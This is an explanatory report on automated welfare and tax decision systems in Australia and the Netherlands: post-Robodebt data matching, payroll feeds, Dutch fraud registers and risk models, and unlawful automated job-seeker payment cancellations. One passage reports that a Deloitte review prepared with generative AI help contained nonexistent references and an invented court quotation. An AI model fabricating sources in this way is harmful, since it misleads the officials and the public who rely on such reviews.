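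None of the three steps closed the data feeds from the tax office. The ATO's *Exchanging data with other Australian Government agencies* (2025) lists several. Each week the office sends about 100,000 records from employment declarations to Centrelink, the part of Services Australia that pays benefits. About 12% of them belong to Centrelink clients, and Centrelink uses these to make sure unemployment benefits stop once a person starts work. A daily exchange of income data supports family payments and childcare subsidies, including the immediate recovery of debts. Another feed identifies recipients who also get money from trusts.

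Staff might not decide every case in these programmes. The ATO mentions later checks on whether people had declared trust income, but it does not say who or what makes the decision in the other exchanges. In the income reviews that continued after Robodebt, staff were supposed to weigh the tax data against other evidence, such as payslips, letters from employers and bank statements.

It is also hard to know how much of the old matching is still running in 2026. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), whose evidence runs to November 2025, found that Services Australia had written 32 data-matching protocols since 1991 and published 13 of them. A protocol sets out what an agency matches and why. The published ones did not show whether a programme was active, ended or on hold for legal review.

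The biggest new data source is Single Touch Payroll, through which employers report wages and tax from their payroll software each time they pay staff. Services Australia announced in 2020, a few months after agreeing to the Robodebt refunds, that it would match this data with its own records. It expected to receive 460 million pay events for 10 to 12 million people in 2020–21, according to iTnews' *Services Australia prepares to match payroll data to prevent overpayments*. That is about 38 to 46 pay events per person, whereas Robodebt often had a single yearly figure from each employer. The data arrives daily and includes partners and former partners whose income could affect someone's payment.

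Services Australia planned to use the payroll feed to fill in parts of a recipient's income report, which the recipient would then check. If the reported income differed a lot from the payroll data, the system would prompt the recipient to review it. The agency promised not to make decisions on payroll data alone. In its 2019 budget, the government expected automating income reports to save $2.1 billion over four years. Payroll matching was still running in 2025, when ANAO examined it.

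This feed could have prevented Daniel's debt. Services Australia would have seen his wages from July to December as he received them, and nothing after he lost his job, so it would have had no yearly total to average and he would have had no discrepancy to explain. Payroll data can also prevent real overpayments. A recipient who forgets to report a shift can correct the report that fortnight, before small mistakes add up to a large debt over several years.

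Averaging may not have ended completely. A 2020 Act shifted the income test towards counting income when an employer pays it, but it provides for averaging when the agency cannot work out the period a payment covers. Browne and Brumby-Rendell noted that casual workers could have difficulty reporting those periods. Unlike Robodebt's averaging, this averaging has a basis in statute.

Payroll data is a concern because it would suit a future automated debt scheme much better than the yearly tax data did. It is more detailed, it arrives daily, and Services Australia has already built the links between it and individual recipients. It would also weaken the objection that ended Robodebt. The orders in *Amato* relied on averaged data being unable to prove a debt, but dated pay records sometimes could. A computer that issued debts from those records could still match the wrong person, repeat an employer's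 mistake or write to an old address, and the recipient would still have to correct the error.

Apart from the laws on computer decisions, the main barrier to such a scheme is the agency's own undertaking, which would be easier to drop than a statute. So far the evidence better supports the benign reading. The known uses of the payroll data are filling in forms and prompting people to check them, and there is no sign that Services Australia has issued debts from that data alone. The payroll feed is also not really a leftover from Robodebt. Officials were expecting payroll reporting before Robodebt began, and Australia would probably have it today even without income averaging. Still, the feed gave the agency a fuller picture of recipients' earnings after the reversal than it had before.

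In December 2024 the payroll data reached another part of the welfare system. Chen (2024), in *ATO shares payroll data to monitor mutual obligations, provider claims*, reported that the ATO would share records on about 46,000 people with the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. This department runs employment services for job seekers, who can lose their payments under a separate penalty system. It had three uses in mind:

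- checking whether employers qualified for wage subsidies of up to $10,000
- checking whether the private companies that help people find work had earned the fees they claimed
- finding job seekers who had worked and prompting them to claim the activity points they had earned by it

The last of these would help people meet their requirements. The same match could also reveal work that someone had not reported, so it matters that the department was not allowed to use the data for overpayment, fraud or compliance action. The department said that no consequences would follow during the initial share, so neither staff nor a computer had decisions to make about individuals. The transfer was a one-off, but it was also a first phase, and a parliamentary inquiry had recommended fully integrating payroll data into employment services. It is unclear whether a second phase had begun by 2026, and on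 what terms.

### Were the exchanges lawful?

Besides income averaging, the Royal Commission questioned whether the ATO had been entitled to give Human Services the income data. Tax officers could disclose it for the administration of social security law, and the ATO maintained that it had acted lawfully. As King reported, the Commission reasoned that an officer could not be satisfied of that purpose without knowing how Human Services would use the data, which Human Services had not explained. The protocol between the two agencies did not describe the use accurately either. The Commission concluded that there was "a serious question" about the disclosures but did not find them illegal.

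It also found that Human Services had matched some people to the wrong records and had failed to destroy data after using it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended getting legal advice on the whole exchange between the two agencies as it then operated, and reviewing the agreements and protocols behind it. It did not ask the government to suspend the exchange in the meantime.

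The government accepted both recommendations. By November 2024 it reported that it had carried out the one on legal advice and was still working on the review. ANAO then examined the evidence and found that neither the legal advice nor the review had covered the Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act 1990, which regulates the matching of tax file numbers, the personal numbers that identify Australian taxpayers.

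By 2016–17, as Robodebt was expanding, Services Australia had stopped matching under that Act and moved to voluntary privacy guidelines. The Act limits matching to nine cycles a year and requires regular reports to Parliament, so the move allowed more frequent exchanges and ended the reports. The ANAO found no documented reason for the change and no final legal advice. Six of the nine protocols it assessed involved matching with tax file numbers, which the guidelines generally do not cover.

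The ATO still lists an exchange with a unit inside Services Australia under the 1990 Act, with up to nine cycles a year. This may refer to matching for veterans' payments, because the Information Commissioner told the Royal Commission that in 2019 only the Department of Veterans' Affairs still used the Act, with technical help from Services Australia. The listing could also be out of date.

In July 2025 Services Australia told the auditors that it had asked its legal adviser to consider the Act as well, and in November the advice was still unfinished. The agency agreed to publish its protocols with their dates of operation. Social Services supported an independent review, which could lead to the Act being amended or repealed. All of this happened more than two years after the Royal Commission reported, and the payroll exchange had kept running.

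The rules for deleting the data were also unsettled. The protocol for the expanded payroll feed cites a disposal authority (the official permission for destroying government records) that has not been in force since July 2019. In July 2025 Services Australia was still developing a new policy. Until it has one, it is unclear how long the agency will keep the matched records or whether they will form a permanent register.

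### Machine-learning trials on debt and fraud

Services Australia still has a backlog of potential debts, and in late 2024 it tried using machine learning to sort them. The model identified cases likely to end as "finalised, no debt" so that staff could close them quickly. Staff still made the decisions. Earlier audits had put such cases at about 7% of debt determinations, according to iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases*. Officials told a Senate hearing in February 2025 that the model might also help them give simple cases to new staff and complicated ones to experienced staff.

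In a second trial, the agency wanted to detect fraud by criminals who had taken over a recipient's identity and were trying to redirect the payments. It also wanted to improve its checks on disaster relief claims. A computer already picked out suspicious claims, and staff either released them or contacted the claimant.

People wrote Robodebt's rules, and the computer applied them to everyone until someone changed them. The Royal Commission called this design "extremely rigid" in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A machine-learning model, by contrast, generally derives its own patterns from past cases. If the debt model learned from old debt decisions, the choice of decisions would matter a good deal, because the agency had to cancel more than half a million of them.

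The debt trial seems fairly harmless as officials described it, because the computer did not raise debts and its suggestions led towards closing cases. If it wrongly marked a case as "no debt" and staff accepted this, the government would lose money, but nobody would receive a false demand. However, a model that ranks people by how unlikely they are to owe money also identifies those most likely to owe it. The agency could use the same ranking to choose whom to pursue, although officials did not propose this.

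Services Australia had no set plan to put either tool into regular use. Its chief executive, David Hazlehurst, told the hearing that the agency was "a long, long way" from deploying anything and had no current plans to let AI decide entitlements. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, thought such a step would need a government decision. The agency's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* (2025), last updated that October, left open a broader use of AI to improve its services. There seems to be no public account of whether either trial had gone further by 2026.

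## The Dutch tax authority: fraud lists and risk models switched off, similar systems kept

Between 2018 and 2020 the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, stopped using three systems. FSV was a register of fraud suspicions. The benefits risk classification model scored applications for rent and childcare allowances. RAM was a database in which tax inspectors searched for people and businesses to check. All three influenced whom staff looked at, but none could issue a debt or a fraud finding on its own.

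Toeslagen, which pays the allowances, and the customs service were branches of the tax authority until the finance ministry split them off in 2020. Their staff still shared some of the tax authority's systems in 2025.

### FSV, a register of fraud suspicions

Tax authority staff used FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening, roughly "fraud signalling facility"), which an outside company had built, from 4 November 2013. An administrator who worked on the project later told the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) that nobody involved knew privacy law. The regulator obtained a copy of the database and interviewed users for its report *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021).

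Each entry, or "signal", contained a person's citizen service number, some standard fields, a large free-text box and sometimes an attachment such as an email or photo. Staff entered anonymous tips, reports from the police and municipalities, and cases of established fraud. Until early 2018 they also uploaded in bulk all the income tax returns that automated fraud rules had picked out, so someone could end up in the register because a deduction on their return had matched a rule.

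By the end, FSV contained 542,284 signals about at least 244,273 people. Some signals dated from 2000 because the tax authority had copied an older register into FSV. 1,782 of the people were minors when staff added them.

When an employee added a signal to FSV, the system showed how many times the person's citizen number already appeared there. According to an internal assessment, the idea was that one tip meant nothing but two could justify an investigation. The count did not distinguish an anonymous tip from confirmed fraud.

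Officials handling tax returns and benefit applications looked people up in FSV by hand. Benefits staff also consulted it when they considered a fine or decided whether someone in debt could have a personal payment plan. Three risk models for VAT returns used an FSV entry as a sign of risk. Benefits staff put some people from FSV on a separate supervision list, and for a long time afterwards an official had to check every application or change those people submitted. State secretary van Huffelen acknowledged in Ministerie van Financiën's *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021) that it was unclear why staff had listed some people and not others.

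The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the tax authority had never clearly defined what FSV was for. Staff had labelled some people fraudsters without a proper investigation, and when an investigation cleared someone, they often left the suspicion in the register. The register also contained medical details, nationalities and criminal records. No law was precise enough to permit a register on this scale. Most people did not know they were in it, even when an official questioned them because of a signal.

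Security was also poor. Of the 4,249 employees with access, 930 could change entries. Staff exported signals to spreadsheets that colleagues without permission could open, and FSV kept no record of who had looked at what.

The tax authority knew about many of these problems well before it acted. A quick privacy check in April 2018 found faults in security and data retention, and a full assessment in November 2019 concluded that an improved application should replace FSV. Journalists started asking about FSV in early February 2020. On 27 February the tax authority removed the component that connected users to FSV, which blocked access but did not erase the database.

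### The FSV copies and the data vault

The tax authority deleted every signal recorded in the register before 2014, which by the regulator's yearly counts was 279,332 signals, or just over half of the total. But it kept one backup from before the deletion and another from after it, both in a secured environment, as the government told parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2020).

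Under the rules in force that October, a director-general had to approve any further copy, and the tax authority's head of information security oversaw its use. The data protection authority received a copy for its investigation. A small group of staff used another to answer people who asked whether they had been in FSV. They worked from the version before the clean-up, so someone listed only in 2012 could still find out. The government also planned to give the relevant part of FSV to the organisation compensating parents for the childcare benefits scandal. It intended to keep the copies until nobody needed them for these purposes.

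None of these uses involved choosing people to investigate. The old permissions were gone, and much of the data was out of date or wrong, so the backups would have been a poor basis for a new fraud register. They were mainly useful as evidence for the people listed in them.

Such data also survived outside the backups. In 2021 two people asked whether they were on any of the tax authority's blacklists, and the finance minister replied that they were not in FSV. On 30 September 2026 the country's highest administrative court found this answer inadequate, according to Raad van State's *Minister van Financiën moet nieuw besluit nemen op AVG-verzoek* (2026). The minister had not searched a "data vault" that the tax authority had used since 2019, which held an estimated 25 million files, some relevant to FSV and the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority also had many other closed-off digital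 environments. The court ordered the minister to search every file and system that had ever held fraud signals, including the vault.

So the tight rules for the backups covered only part of what the tax authority had kept. They also did not stop new information about possible tax evasion from coming in. In January 2026, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2026) described what the tax authority still receives, from anonymous tips to prosecutors' reports of seized cash. The tax authority needs some successor to FSV to record and assess this information.

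### How the benefits model ranked applications

Toeslagen's risk classification model worked with applications, whereas FSV was a list of people. The model's main input was the monthly draft decisions from the payment system, TVS. Toeslagen added other data, such as the number of people registered at the applicant's address.

Staff built the model in 2013 from applications that officials had found to be correct or incorrect, including some cases from FSV's predecessor. They later added the results of checks that the model had prompted, along with some randomly chosen applications. If the model sent many applications from one group to strict officials, they would find more errors in that group, and those errors would become new evidence that the group was risky. The random cases would have reduced this problem to an extent that depends on how many there were.

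Analysts and enforcement staff proposed the indicators, and the model calculated which ones best separated correct applications from incorrect ones. It also set the thresholds, for example at 10 kilometres from the childcare provider if errors were more common among families who lived farther away. The more sharply an indicator separated the two groups, the more it added to the risk score, though some values lowered the score. In practice, a small personal contribution by the parent to the childcare bill was often a strong sign of risk.

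Indicators also affected one another, so removing one would have changed the effect of the others. For example, two people registered at an address might be a single parent and a child, or two adults without children. The second situation is unusual for a childcare claim, so the model combined the number of people at the address with the number of children there. It also recalculated the weights whenever staff added examples, so van Huffelen could not give parliament the fixed list of weights it asked for.

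Each application received a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. Toeslagen started with the highest scores and selected as many applications as its staff had time to check. The application with the 800th-highest score might be checked in a month with room for 1,000 checks but not in a month with room for 500. A computer then removed applications in which nothing had changed, those under objection and those that staff had recently checked.

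One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Applicants with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Toeslagen had included the indicator partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because staff thought foreign applicants made more mistakes. It dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019, by which time it predicted little. The data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that using nationality in this way had been unlawful and discriminatory.

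After nationality was removed from the childcare model, Toeslagen examined the 1,000 highest scores from a month in 2019. People without Dutch nationality were still overrepresented, as were single parents, city dwellers and families with incomes below €20,000. This is partly because families with low incomes receive the largest allowances. Van Huffelen acknowledged that bias might also have played a role. Other indicators could have acted as proxies for nationality, for example if foreign applicants more often had low incomes.

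### Why blind checks did not protect parents

The tax authority withheld the risk score and the reason for selection from the officials who checked applications. In principle this was a safeguard, because the officials could not defer to a score they had not seen. Michigan's staff, by contrast, saw what MiDAS had flagged.

Officials who did not know what had raised an application's risk score could not ask the parent about it. If the cause was the distance to the childcare provider, for example, the parent might have explained it over the phone. Instead, officials checked the application against the legal requirements and asked for whatever evidence they thought necessary, which could be a few documents or complete records covering a long period. Requesting more documents made it more likely that a parent would miss one or that Toeslagen would lose one.

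The consequences were severe because Toeslagen applied the law very strictly until October 2019. An official who found that a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution could treat the whole allowance as undue. If a parent received €10,000 and had left €200 of their share of the bill unpaid, Toeslagen could demand back the full €10,000. A milder rule would have protected these parents even with the model running. The model only selected files for an official to review, but people with the highest scores were more likely to face a large correction, as van Huffelen wrote in the second Ministerie van Financiën letter.

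Toeslagen stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff who did the checks to deal with a growing pile of objections and complaints. It could presumably have restarted the model until July 2020, when managers ruled this out because nobody had properly described the privacy risks and the measures against them in the required assessment. They approved that assessment in March 2021, more than a year after the model had stopped running.

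### What Toeslagen kept

Toeslagen still wanted a way to choose applications for checking. In 2021 it tested a simpler selection model on 500 rent allowance applications. Staff chose the indicators from experience, such as an applicant changing the rent three times in quick succession. The indicators had no weights, and one match was enough to select an application. Officials knew why they had received a case, told the applicant the reason, and had to start on the case within a month. Giving officials the reason reversed the blind check, and it was a sensible change because they could go straight to the likely mistake and help correct it.

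Van Huffelen promised to inform parliament before Toeslagen put this model into regular use. She also promised an inventory of models that used risk scores or indicators in a way comparable to the old model. Staff reviewed more than 120 information products in Toeslagen's regular organisation and in the one that compensates parents. In October 2022 the Ministerie van Financiën reported that they had found only one comparable model in use, which parliament already knew about.

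Toeslagen had started developing that model in 2018 to predict who would have trouble repaying an allowance about six months later. Like the old model, it ranked people by risk using patterns in past cases. People with the highest scores got personal guidance to help them avoid debt, so a wrong prediction would mostly waste an adviser's time.

### RAM, a database for inspectors' own searches

Despite its name, RAM (Risico Analyse Model) was a database of tax and other information about citizens and businesses. Unlike Toeslagen's model, it had no fixed scoring formula. Inspectors chose their own criteria, produced a list of people who met them and could export the list freely. The tax authority used RAM from 1998 until 25 May 2018, when the EU's data protection regulation took effect.

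The accounting firm KPMG investigated RAM for the government and reported in February 2025. Much of the information about RAM had disappeared by then, so the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, based its conclusions on KPMG's work. Its *Onderzoek naar RAM en de 'met RAM vergelijkbare systemen'* (2025) concluded that the tax authority had unlawfully processed personal data, including criminal records, and had left the exported lists unsecured. The tax authority had also not notified its supervisors about RAM, although the law then required it to, so they could not intervene.

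The regulator estimated that inspectors had made about 500,000 selections over 20 years. Investigators found the resulting lists for only 1,170 of these, less than 0.25%. In 14 of the lists, inspectors had selected people with Bulgarian, Romanian, Afghan or Albanian nationality, and in 61 they had used postcodes. The regulator called such processing discriminatory because nobody had given an objective justification for it. The surviving lists are not a random sample, so there is no way to tell how common these searches were.

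The government accepted that the tax authority should never have used RAM, but said that being on a discriminatory list did not prove that a taxpayer had suffered any consequences. That is a fair point about individual cases. The government had the surviving lists investigated, but most people's cases can't be checked because the other lists are missing. The regulator expected only a small share of those harmed to qualify for compensation. It considered the violations serious enough for a heavy penalty but imposed none because they were more than seven years old.

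RAM's main fault was that nobody checked what its users searched for. This was almost the opposite of auto-adjudication, because a person was in charge of every search.

### The six systems similar to RAM

KPMG also found six systems still in use with functions similar to RAM's, five at the tax authority and one at customs. Toeslagen's inventory had covered a different organisation and had looked for models that score or select applications. The two results are therefore compatible, and the number of risky systems did not rise from one to six between 2022 and 2025.

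The data protection authority inspected all six in the spring of 2025 and reported in July. None of them let employees make their own risk selections, which the regulator considered the worst feature of RAM. The five at the tax authority only displayed or supplied information about taxpayers. PRISMA, the customs system, selected cases for checking, but with rules set in advance.

| System | Purpose | Risk to personal data | End date planned in December 2025 |
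|---|---|---|---|
| Informatiesjabloon | Supplying data on groups of taxpayers as spreadsheets | High | End of 2027 |
| KTA | Showing almost all data on one taxpayer | High | 2028 |
| GRUFF | Visualising data for analysis | Medium | 2026 |
| IHP | Supporting debt collection | Low | 2026 |
| SMOB | Supporting VAT work | Low | 2026 |
| PRISMA | Selecting customs checks | Low | None |

As with FSV and RAM, the tax authority lost control of personal data from Informatiesjabloon once an employee had received it in a spreadsheet. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this processing unlawful. The problem with KTA was that 18,000 employees could open every screen, including outdated information, whatever their job. The regulator wanted both systems gone as soon as possible, but decided against an immediate stop because it would disrupt the tax authority's public work too much. Michigan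 likewise kept MiDAS running because it depended on the system.

State secretary van Oostenbruggen replied the next day, agreeing that both systems had to be discontinued and ordering cuts in access to them, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. The tax authority had already withdrawn 4,000 of the original 22,000 KTA permissions, leaving the 18,000 that the regulator reported, and planned to withdraw another 5,000.

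Van Oostenbruggen disagreed with the regulator on one point, its argument that staff could work out someone's sexual orientation from data on their partner and both people's sex. He replied that tax law requires the authority to know about partners, and that two friends or a brother and sister who buy a home together can also count as partners. The inference would therefore often be wrong, but a wrong guess about someone's sexuality can also harm them. The tax authority later removed the sex field from Informatiesjabloon anyway.

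In December 2025 the next state secretary, Eugène Heijnen, set out the timetable in Ministerie van Financiën's *Toezeggingen en moties over het Risico Analyse Model (RAM) van de Belastingdienst* (2025). The number of KTA users had fallen to 13,000. A new application called Inzicht was to replace KTA and show employees only the data they needed for each task, but the tax authority had to build a separate view for each type of work and its IT schedule was full. The timetable ran to 2028, which the regulator thought was a long way off. The regulator planned to investigate around the end of 2026 whether the interim measures had reduced the risks enough. If they had not, it might ban KTA from 1 December 2027.

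Heijnen also rejected parliament's request to inform people if any of the systems had unlawfully processed their data in the past six years. He answered that there was no reason to assume anyone had been disadvantaged, so nobody needed to be told. But parliament had asked about unlawful processing, which the regulator had found in Informatiesjabloon, and people may want to know about that even if it did not disadvantage them.

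Both high-risk systems were still in use in November 2026. That month, state secretary Eelco Eerenberg sent parliament a new report from the regulator along with a letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026). The regulator had found that the tax authority fell short on 10 of the 12 points it examined, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). A section of the letter is headed "Stopping unlawful systems", but two of these systems will run until 2027 and 2028, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Eerenberg laat de Belastingdienst jouw gegevens nog jaren onvoldoende beschermen* (2026), a critical article on a partisan site that quotes the letter at length.

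### How the agencies select cases now

Toeslagen had always used other methods alongside the risk classification model, and in December 2021 van Huffelen described two that it was still using. In themed checks, staff searched for a particular kind of error, such as applicants who had moved in with someone but had not updated their allowance. When a childcare allowance exceeded a certain yearly amount, staff contacted the parent before approving it. This threshold is easy to explain and to challenge, but it still singles out parents with low incomes, because they receive the most.

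Only the applications that Toeslagen had selected waited for a manual check, so computers probably made routine awards without an official, both before and after the model stopped. Automating these awards is much less risky than automating fraud findings, though a wrong figure in TVS could still lead to a demand for repayment later. These descriptions are five years old, and Toeslagen may since have changed how it selects cases or which awards it automates.

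The tax authority has about 100 selection instruments, which determine which returns, applications or requests an employee reviews. The data protection authority had earlier found that half of them rested on general experience or lacked proper documentation. By mid-2026 the tax authority had tested only a few, and it planned to test 40 by the end of the year and the rest in 2027. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard, Eerenberg wrote that the tests had so far given no reason to change or stop any instrument, but this is only mildly reassuring when so few had been tested.

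It is also unclear how effective the employees' review is. Where an instrument's result has serious consequences, the law can require a person to assess it properly first. Dagblad010 reported that the tax authority could not demonstrate that this was happening. Employees may be doing more than approving what the computer selects, but after all these investigations the tax authority should be able to show that.

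In a letter published in March 2026, the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2026), accepted that the tax authority needs automated selection, but warned of tougher enforcement if improvements came late. In September it also agreed that the tax authority could use sensitive personal data in exceptional cases to check for discrimination, according to *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026). Such data could be useful: without data on nationality, for example, nobody could have seen from the 2019 childcare scores that the model still ranked foreign applicants higher after the indicator was removed.

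The tax authority has already paused and restarted selection models at least once. On 20 January 2021 it stopped using two VAT models because it suspected that they broke data protection rules. One looked for a type of cross-border fraud, and the other flagged risky applications for VAT numbers. The Ministerie van Financiën told parliament in 2022 that experts had reviewed the models and the tax authority had decided it could resume using them. The tax authority had already removed a rule that sent applicants to staff because they were in FSV. It later switched off another rule that treated a tax number less than five years old as a sign of risk, which could have singled out recent immigrants. Because the models were still intact, the tax authority could restart them after a review without building a new system.

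The FD-monitor, a tool for monitoring tax advisers, may follow the same route. The tax authority stopped using it for enforcement because it could not show that the tool met all legal requirements, but account managers kept using it to prepare for conversations with advisers' firms. Heijnen wrote in the Ministerie van Financiën letter that enforcement staff might be able to use it fully again in the last quarter of 2026, once privacy specialists had completed an assessment.

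## Australia's job-seeker penalties: paused in 2024, restarted in 2026

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF) penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss appointments or other required activities. It can end a person's income, whereas the VAT models that the Dutch tax authority paused and restarted only chose cases for staff to check. Between July 2024 and July 2025 the employment department paused most of the TCF's financial penalties because it had learned that some automated cancellations were unlawful and had doubts about others. On 26 October 2026 it restarted two of the paused powers.

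Robodebt reclaimed past benefits, whereas the TCF cuts off current ones. Services Australia has run parts of both. Under the TCF, it pays the benefits and handles the heavier penalties, while the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the main computer system. Contracted employment companies, known as providers, make many of the early decisions.

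### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

Leila, an invented job seeker, must apply for jobs and attend appointments with her provider to receive a benefit. She starts in the TCF's Green Zone. If she misses an appointment without a valid reason, such as illness or domestic violence, she can get a demerit and move to the Warning Zone, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). After her third demerit, the provider interviews her to check whether the requirements suit her. After her fifth, Services Australia makes its own assessment. She enters the Penalty Zone if it finds her capable of meeting the requirements, and otherwise returns to the Green Zone.

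In the Penalty Zone, Leila loses one week's payment for her first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for her second. The third ends the payment, and she has to wait four weeks and apply again. The full rate of JobSeeker, the main unemployment benefit, was at least $715 a fortnight in mid-2025, so the wait alone cost at least $1,430.

She can also lose her payment much sooner, without reaching the Penalty Zone. If she doesn't sort out a missed appointment within a few days, the TCF suspends her payment and sends her a "reconnection requirement", such as contacting her provider. If she meets it within four weeks, she gets her payment back in full; otherwise, the payment ends.

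The first kind of cancellation is for persistent failures, under section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act. The second is for failing to reconnect, under section 42AM. Before the pauses, people and software divided the work like this:

| Step | Who or what acted |
|---|---|
| Judging whether there was a valid reason | Usually the provider |
| Suspending the payment | Provider or software |
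| Checking capability after three demerits | Provider |
| Checking capability after five demerits | Services Australia officer |
| Judging whether there was a reasonable excuse in the Penalty Zone | Services Australia officer |
| Cancelling for persistent failures | Software, once the officer had recorded the failure |
| Cancelling for failing to reconnect | Software |

Almost a third of job seekers in the main employment programme had no provider in May 2025 and reported their activities online. They can phone a government contact centre instead.

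### How "must" became "may" without a change to the software

Until 8 April 2022, officers had to reduce or cancel a person's payment if they found that the person had persistently failed to meet requirements and had no reasonable excuse for the latest failure. From that date, Parliament changed "must" to "may", and officers had to consider whether a penalty was the right response in the person's circumstances. The government gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

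Nobody changed the software, so when an officer recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, the computer still cancelled the payment immediately, as it had since 2018. Officers could not choose a milder response in the system, and they didn't consider one. They had reviewed every case, but only to decide, as before, whether there had been a failure without a reasonable excuse. Michigan's investigators had a similar problem when they approved fraud findings based on averaged wages.

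The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced the failure to the drafting of the amendment. DEWR thought the new wording would bring the law closer to existing practice, so it planned no changes in practice. In April 2021 Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it understood the change would not affect Services Australia, which raised no further concerns. The bill went to Parliament a month later.

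DEWR's policy staff assumed that the department's lawyers knew how much the software did. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the amendment required. They later told the ombudsman that they had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions.

Routine checks missed the fault because both agencies believed that automatic cancellation was lawful. DEWR tested the software against its business rules, and Services Australia checked whether its officers' decisions had support in law and policy. A cancellation that followed the old procedure would therefore have looked correct.

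From April 2022 to July 2024 the agencies made 985 unlawful cancellation decisions affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using providers over most of that period. Almost a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness or mental illness. Some might have lost their payments even if an officer had considered their circumstances, but there is no way to tell how many.

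By 1 December 2025 DEWR had recommended immediate compensation for 651 people, and 604 had received a total of $872,964. The average was about $1,445, close to four weeks of the lowest full JobSeeker rate, which suggests the compensation mostly replaced the missing payments. People who wanted more had to find old records to support their claims. The ombudsman considered this unfair because the error was the government's, and recommended that DEWR take other losses into account and help people document them.

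### Almost ten months from warning to pause

Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter pointed out the problem in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. On 4 July, almost ten months after the first warning, it paused cancellations for persistent failures. The final advice arrived in September.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations at the first warning, but thought the March draft gave it enough reason to. This seems right, because the system was making only about 36 of these cancellations a month, and pausing them needlessly would have cost the government little. But waiting until July probably allowed more than 100 further cancellations, each of which cost someone at least four weeks' income.

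DEWR did not announce the July pause. It briefed the ombudsman's staff on 27 November and mentioned the pause publicly the next day, in a note to its quarterly statistics.

The software had other faults. In April 2020 DEWR's IT staff discovered that it was keeping people in the Penalty Zone too long, and the following year they found a second error with the same effect. DEWR did not fix these two errors, which together affected 1,165 people, until August and September 2023. The repairs introduced a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties against 73 people. A fourth error put 88 people in the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing them.

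In September 2024, DEWR found a fifth fault, which affected cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks. The software counted the four weeks from the notice of the original failure, but the law counts them from the later notice telling people how to reconnect. DEWR paused these cancellations on 24 September. According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*, the fault dated from December 2020, when DEWR introduced "resolution time", a few days in which people could fix a problem before losing their payment.

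By the ombudsman's timeline, job seekers lost two of the 28 days they should have had to respond, but some may have lost more. Services Australia's *Re-engaging job seekers* gives an example in which someone misses an appointment on 4 May 2022, has their payment suspended on 11 May and loses it on 2 June. If the reconnection notice came with the suspension, that person had only 22 days to respond.

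### Which pause did the 45 later cancellations breach?

The ombudsman also reported that 45 people had received automated cancellations after the secretary had decided to pause them. A footnote in the first report attributes all 45 to the power to cancel for failing to reconnect. DEWR did not pause that power until 24 September, so using it in August would not have breached a pause. The main text mentions the 45 cancellations directly after the pause of 4 July, which can give the impression that the software ignored that earlier pause.

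*Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, a joint statement by five welfare and legal groups (Antipoverty Centre, 2026), put cancellations under these rules at more than 80,000 in one year before the pause. At that rate, there would have been about 18,000 between 4 July and 24 September. The much lower count is further evidence that the 45 were almost certainly people whose payments the software cancelled after the September pause. The software did not yet fully apply the secretary's decision, just as it had not fully applied the 2022 amendment.

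In 2025 DEWR paused three more sets of penalties. In March it stopped reducing payments for persistent failures and stopped penalising people who had lost a job through their own actions. In July it stopped suspending and cancelling the payments of people who refused work.

### Deloitte's review of the software

DEWR hired the consultancy Deloitte to compare the TCF software with the department's policy and business rules. Deloitte completed the review in June 2025, using generative AI to help prepare the report. In October 2025 it reissued the report to remove references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The findings and recommendations did not change.

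According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's summary of its review, Deloitte could not give an assurance that the system's decisions were sound. The software had become increasingly unstable and more likely to produce flawed decisions, and its logic did not match the policy or the intent of the law. Flaws in the original design and unexpected effects of later changes had both harmed job seekers. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare body, highlighted Deloitte's finding that the system applied penalties and suspensions automatically without enough safeguards.

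In its response to the ombudsman, DEWR largely agreed, acknowledging that neither the original 2018 system nor the 2022 changes had properly translated the law into decisions and software. It also said that its legal, policy and operational staff had checked different parts of the TCF separately, and that this was inadequate for such a complex system.

### What kept running during the pause

The TCF continued to apply to most job seekers. DEWR changed its systems so that the paused penalties would not take effect, but people still had to meet their requirements. Providers could still give demerits, as the Antipoverty Centre explained in *Employment secretary admits to questionable legality of Centrelink payment penalties*.

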